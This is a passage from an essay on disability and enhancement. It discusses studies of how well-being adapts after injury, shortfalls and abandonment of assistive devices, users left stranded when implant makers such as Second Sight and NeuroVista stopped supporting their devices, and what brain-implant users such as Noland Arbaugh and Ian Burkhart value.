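One explanation is that disabled people mean something different by "good". *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper on patients who are conscious but can't show it by moving, accepts that people tend to rate their health against others of their age, but argues that such shifts in standards can't be the main explanation. Healthy people also predict badly what paralysis would be like, because they think about what they would lose and forget how much of their day would stay the same.

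People also change after they become disabled. The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014) quotes the disability scholar Tom Shakespeare, who describes several such changes. In adaptation, a paralysed person wheels to the shops instead of walking. In coping, someone who once wanted a ten-mile ramble becomes content with half a mile. In accommodation, a person comes to value other things.

Studies that follow people over time suggest that this recovery is real but incomplete. *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury* (Dixon, Derrett and colleagues, 2023) tracked people in New Zealand. At the first interview, 90 per cent said they had been satisfied with life before the injury. Eighteen months after the injury 67 per cent were satisfied, and after ten years 78 per cent were. But people may remember life before an accident as better than it was, and only 63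 of the original 118 remained at the end, with somewhat milder injuries on average. New Zealand also replaces up to 80 per cent of the income of people injured in accidents, so the results might be worse elsewhere.

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, compared the mental well-being of the same people before and after they became disabled. They estimated that people recover about 30 to 50 per cent of the well-being they lose, depending on how severe the disability is. Averages also hide differences between groups. *Self-rated health and quality of life in adults attending regional disability services*, an Irish study, reports that adults with intellectual disabilities rated their quality of life above that of the general population, while those with physical or sensory disabilities rated theirs below it.

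The studies show that nondisabled people overestimate how bad it is to be disabled, and that many people who become disabled are still less satisfied with their lives years later. Savulescu and Kahane could cite the second finding to support their view that impairments often lower well-being. But the figures don't separate the effects of an impairment from those of pain, poverty or inaccessible buildings, so they don't refute Barnes's view that disability by itself leaves people no worse off.

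These studies also bear on Bostrom's rule that the best judges of a capacity are people who have it. People who lost the use of their legs as adults have lived with and without it. Many would like it back, but some want other things more, and by Bostrom's rule their opinion should count for a good deal. Adaptation could also reduce the rewards of enhancement. If people partly get used to paralysis, they may also partly get used to a brilliant memory and enjoy it less than they had hoped. That is a guess, because everyone in these studies had capacities within the human range. Adaptation is also a weaker objection to a longer healthspan, which would give people more years even if they came to take good health for granted.

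### Going without devices, and giving them up

In a 2022 report, WHO and UNICEF estimated that 2.5 billion people need an assistive product and that almost a billion of them don't have one. They expect 3.5 billion people to need one by 2050. In surveys of 35 countries, the share of people who had the products they needed ranged from 3 to 90 per cent. The totals include spectacles, so most of these people are not severely disabled. But WHO estimates that 80 million people need a wheelchair, and that in some countries only 5 per cent of those who need one have one.

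People in rich countries also go without assistive technology, often because nobody will pay for it. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Disability in America* (2007), many American health plans exclude useful products, and plans sometimes pay for a specialised device when a cheaper ordinary product would work as well.

People don't always use the devices they are given. In a 1993 survey of 227 disabled adults, Betsy Phillips and Hongxin Zhao found that they had given up 29 per cent of their devices. People were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it. Many people also give up artificial arms. A 2007 review by Elaine Biddiss and Tom Chau found average rejection rates among adults of 26 per cent for cable-operated arms and 23 per cent for electric ones. Among children the rates were 45 and 35 per cent. More recently, a team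 in Vienna found that 44 per cent of the 68 arm amputees it surveyed had stopped using their prostheses, although nearly all had electric ones.

Someone with one natural hand can do most things without an artificial one, which is heavy and usually provides no sense of touch. Appearance matters too. Desmond, Layton and colleagues (2018), in *Assistive technology and people*, say that one reason people abandon devices is that they struggle to reconcile them with how they see themselves. Some people stop using a device because they have recovered and no longer need it. But Shew complains that university engineers design artificial hands without ever talking to people who have lost one, and the survey by Phillips and Zhao suggests that failing to consult users is wasteful as well as disrespectful.

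Ordinary faults also get less attention than impressive inventions. In *How Innovation Sets Me Backwards*, Lee (2022) describes a stranger telling her that her wheelchair's manufacturer also made one that could climb stairs. Lee found this hard to believe, because the company couldn't make the clock on her joystick keep the right time.

### When the company stops

The Argus II was an artificial retina for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small wearable computer, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patches of light and could learn to find a doorway or the edge of a pavement. The device cost about $150,000, excluding surgery, and more than 350 people worldwide received one.

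Second Sight, a Californian company, phased out its retinal implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described how this affected users in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022. Terry Byland, who had an implant in each eye, knew that nobody could repair his system if it broke. Ross Doerr learned of the layoffs while his doctors wanted to scan his head, and he struggled to get them the information they needed to tell whether the scan would be safe. Removing an implant requires another operation, so some people keep a device that no longer works in their eye.

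Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an experimental brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medicine in time. The company that made it, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and doctors asked the participants to have their implants removed. Leggett's still worked, and she and her husband tried to buy it, but she eventually had to give it up. She later said that she had lost a part of herself.

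A wheelchair user whose supplier goes bankrupt can buy another chair, and independent mechanics can often repair the old one if they can get parts and software. In 2022 Colorado passed the first US law requiring makers of powered wheelchairs to supply both. People with implants need further protections, such as money set aside for repairs and surgery, and publication of the designs if the maker closes.

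Healthy people who bought enhancements would face the same danger. Someone who relied on an implant for her memory could lose that help if the manufacturer changed its plans. Morphological freedom would not protect her, because a right against interference doesn't oblige a company to keep making spare parts. Drugs and embryo selection carry less of this risk, since other firms can usually make the same drug and a child born after embryo selection doesn't depend on the clinic staying open.

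### What implant users value

People with paralysis often say they would accept a brain implant. Lin, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of brain-computer interface implantation surgery for motor, sensory, and autonomic restoration*, surveyed 71 Californians who had had a stroke or a spinal cord injury. Most were willing to have surgery to regain basic functions, including use of the arms, walking, and bladder and bowel control. Their willingness didn't depend on how much function the hypothetical device would restore, or on how disabled they were. Lin and colleagues warn that people who agree in a survey might not agree to a real operation. The answers may also reflect hope more than a calculation of benefits, since one would expect a device that restored more function to attract more people.

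The few people who have brain implants tend to talk about their relationships with other people. Casey Harrell, who has ALS and uses the speech implant described earlier, said that being unable to communicate was "like you are trapped". Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first user, is paralysed below the shoulders. He has said it meant a lot to play computer games through the night without asking his family to set things up for him, and has joked that the implant gives him an unfair advantage. He also described crying when many of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain and it began to work less well. Neuralink's engineers restored much of its performance by changing the software.

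Ian Burkhart, who broke his neck while diving, joined an earlier trial in Ohio. His implant let him move his own hand in the laboratory, but surgeons removed the implant in 2021 after an infection. He has said it was hard to regain that movement and then lose it again. He now helps run a group through which trial participants advise researchers and companies. These accounts come from a few volunteers, and companies are more likely to publicise the happy ones. Even so, the participants mostly praise independence and companionship rather than abilities that other people lack.

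Others want more than ordinary function. Hugh Herr, whose team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the motorised ankle described earlier, lost both legs below the knee to frostbite as a teenage climber. He made himself artificial legs of adjustable length, with feet that could stand on tiny edges of rock, and climbed routes he could not have managed before. Spiel also wants technology to go beyond assistance, but thinks designers overvalue independence and should make devices that help disabled people rely on one another.

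Hershey valued independence highly, but she thought it came from people as well as machines. Colorado paid an attendant to get her up in the morning and help her to bed at night, and she said this made her more independent. She and Herr might each have had little use for the help the other relied on, so an average of their answers would describe neither of them. Governments can use surveys to find needs they have neglected, but a paraplegic woman who most wants to walk doesn't have to change her mind because most people with her injury have other priorities.
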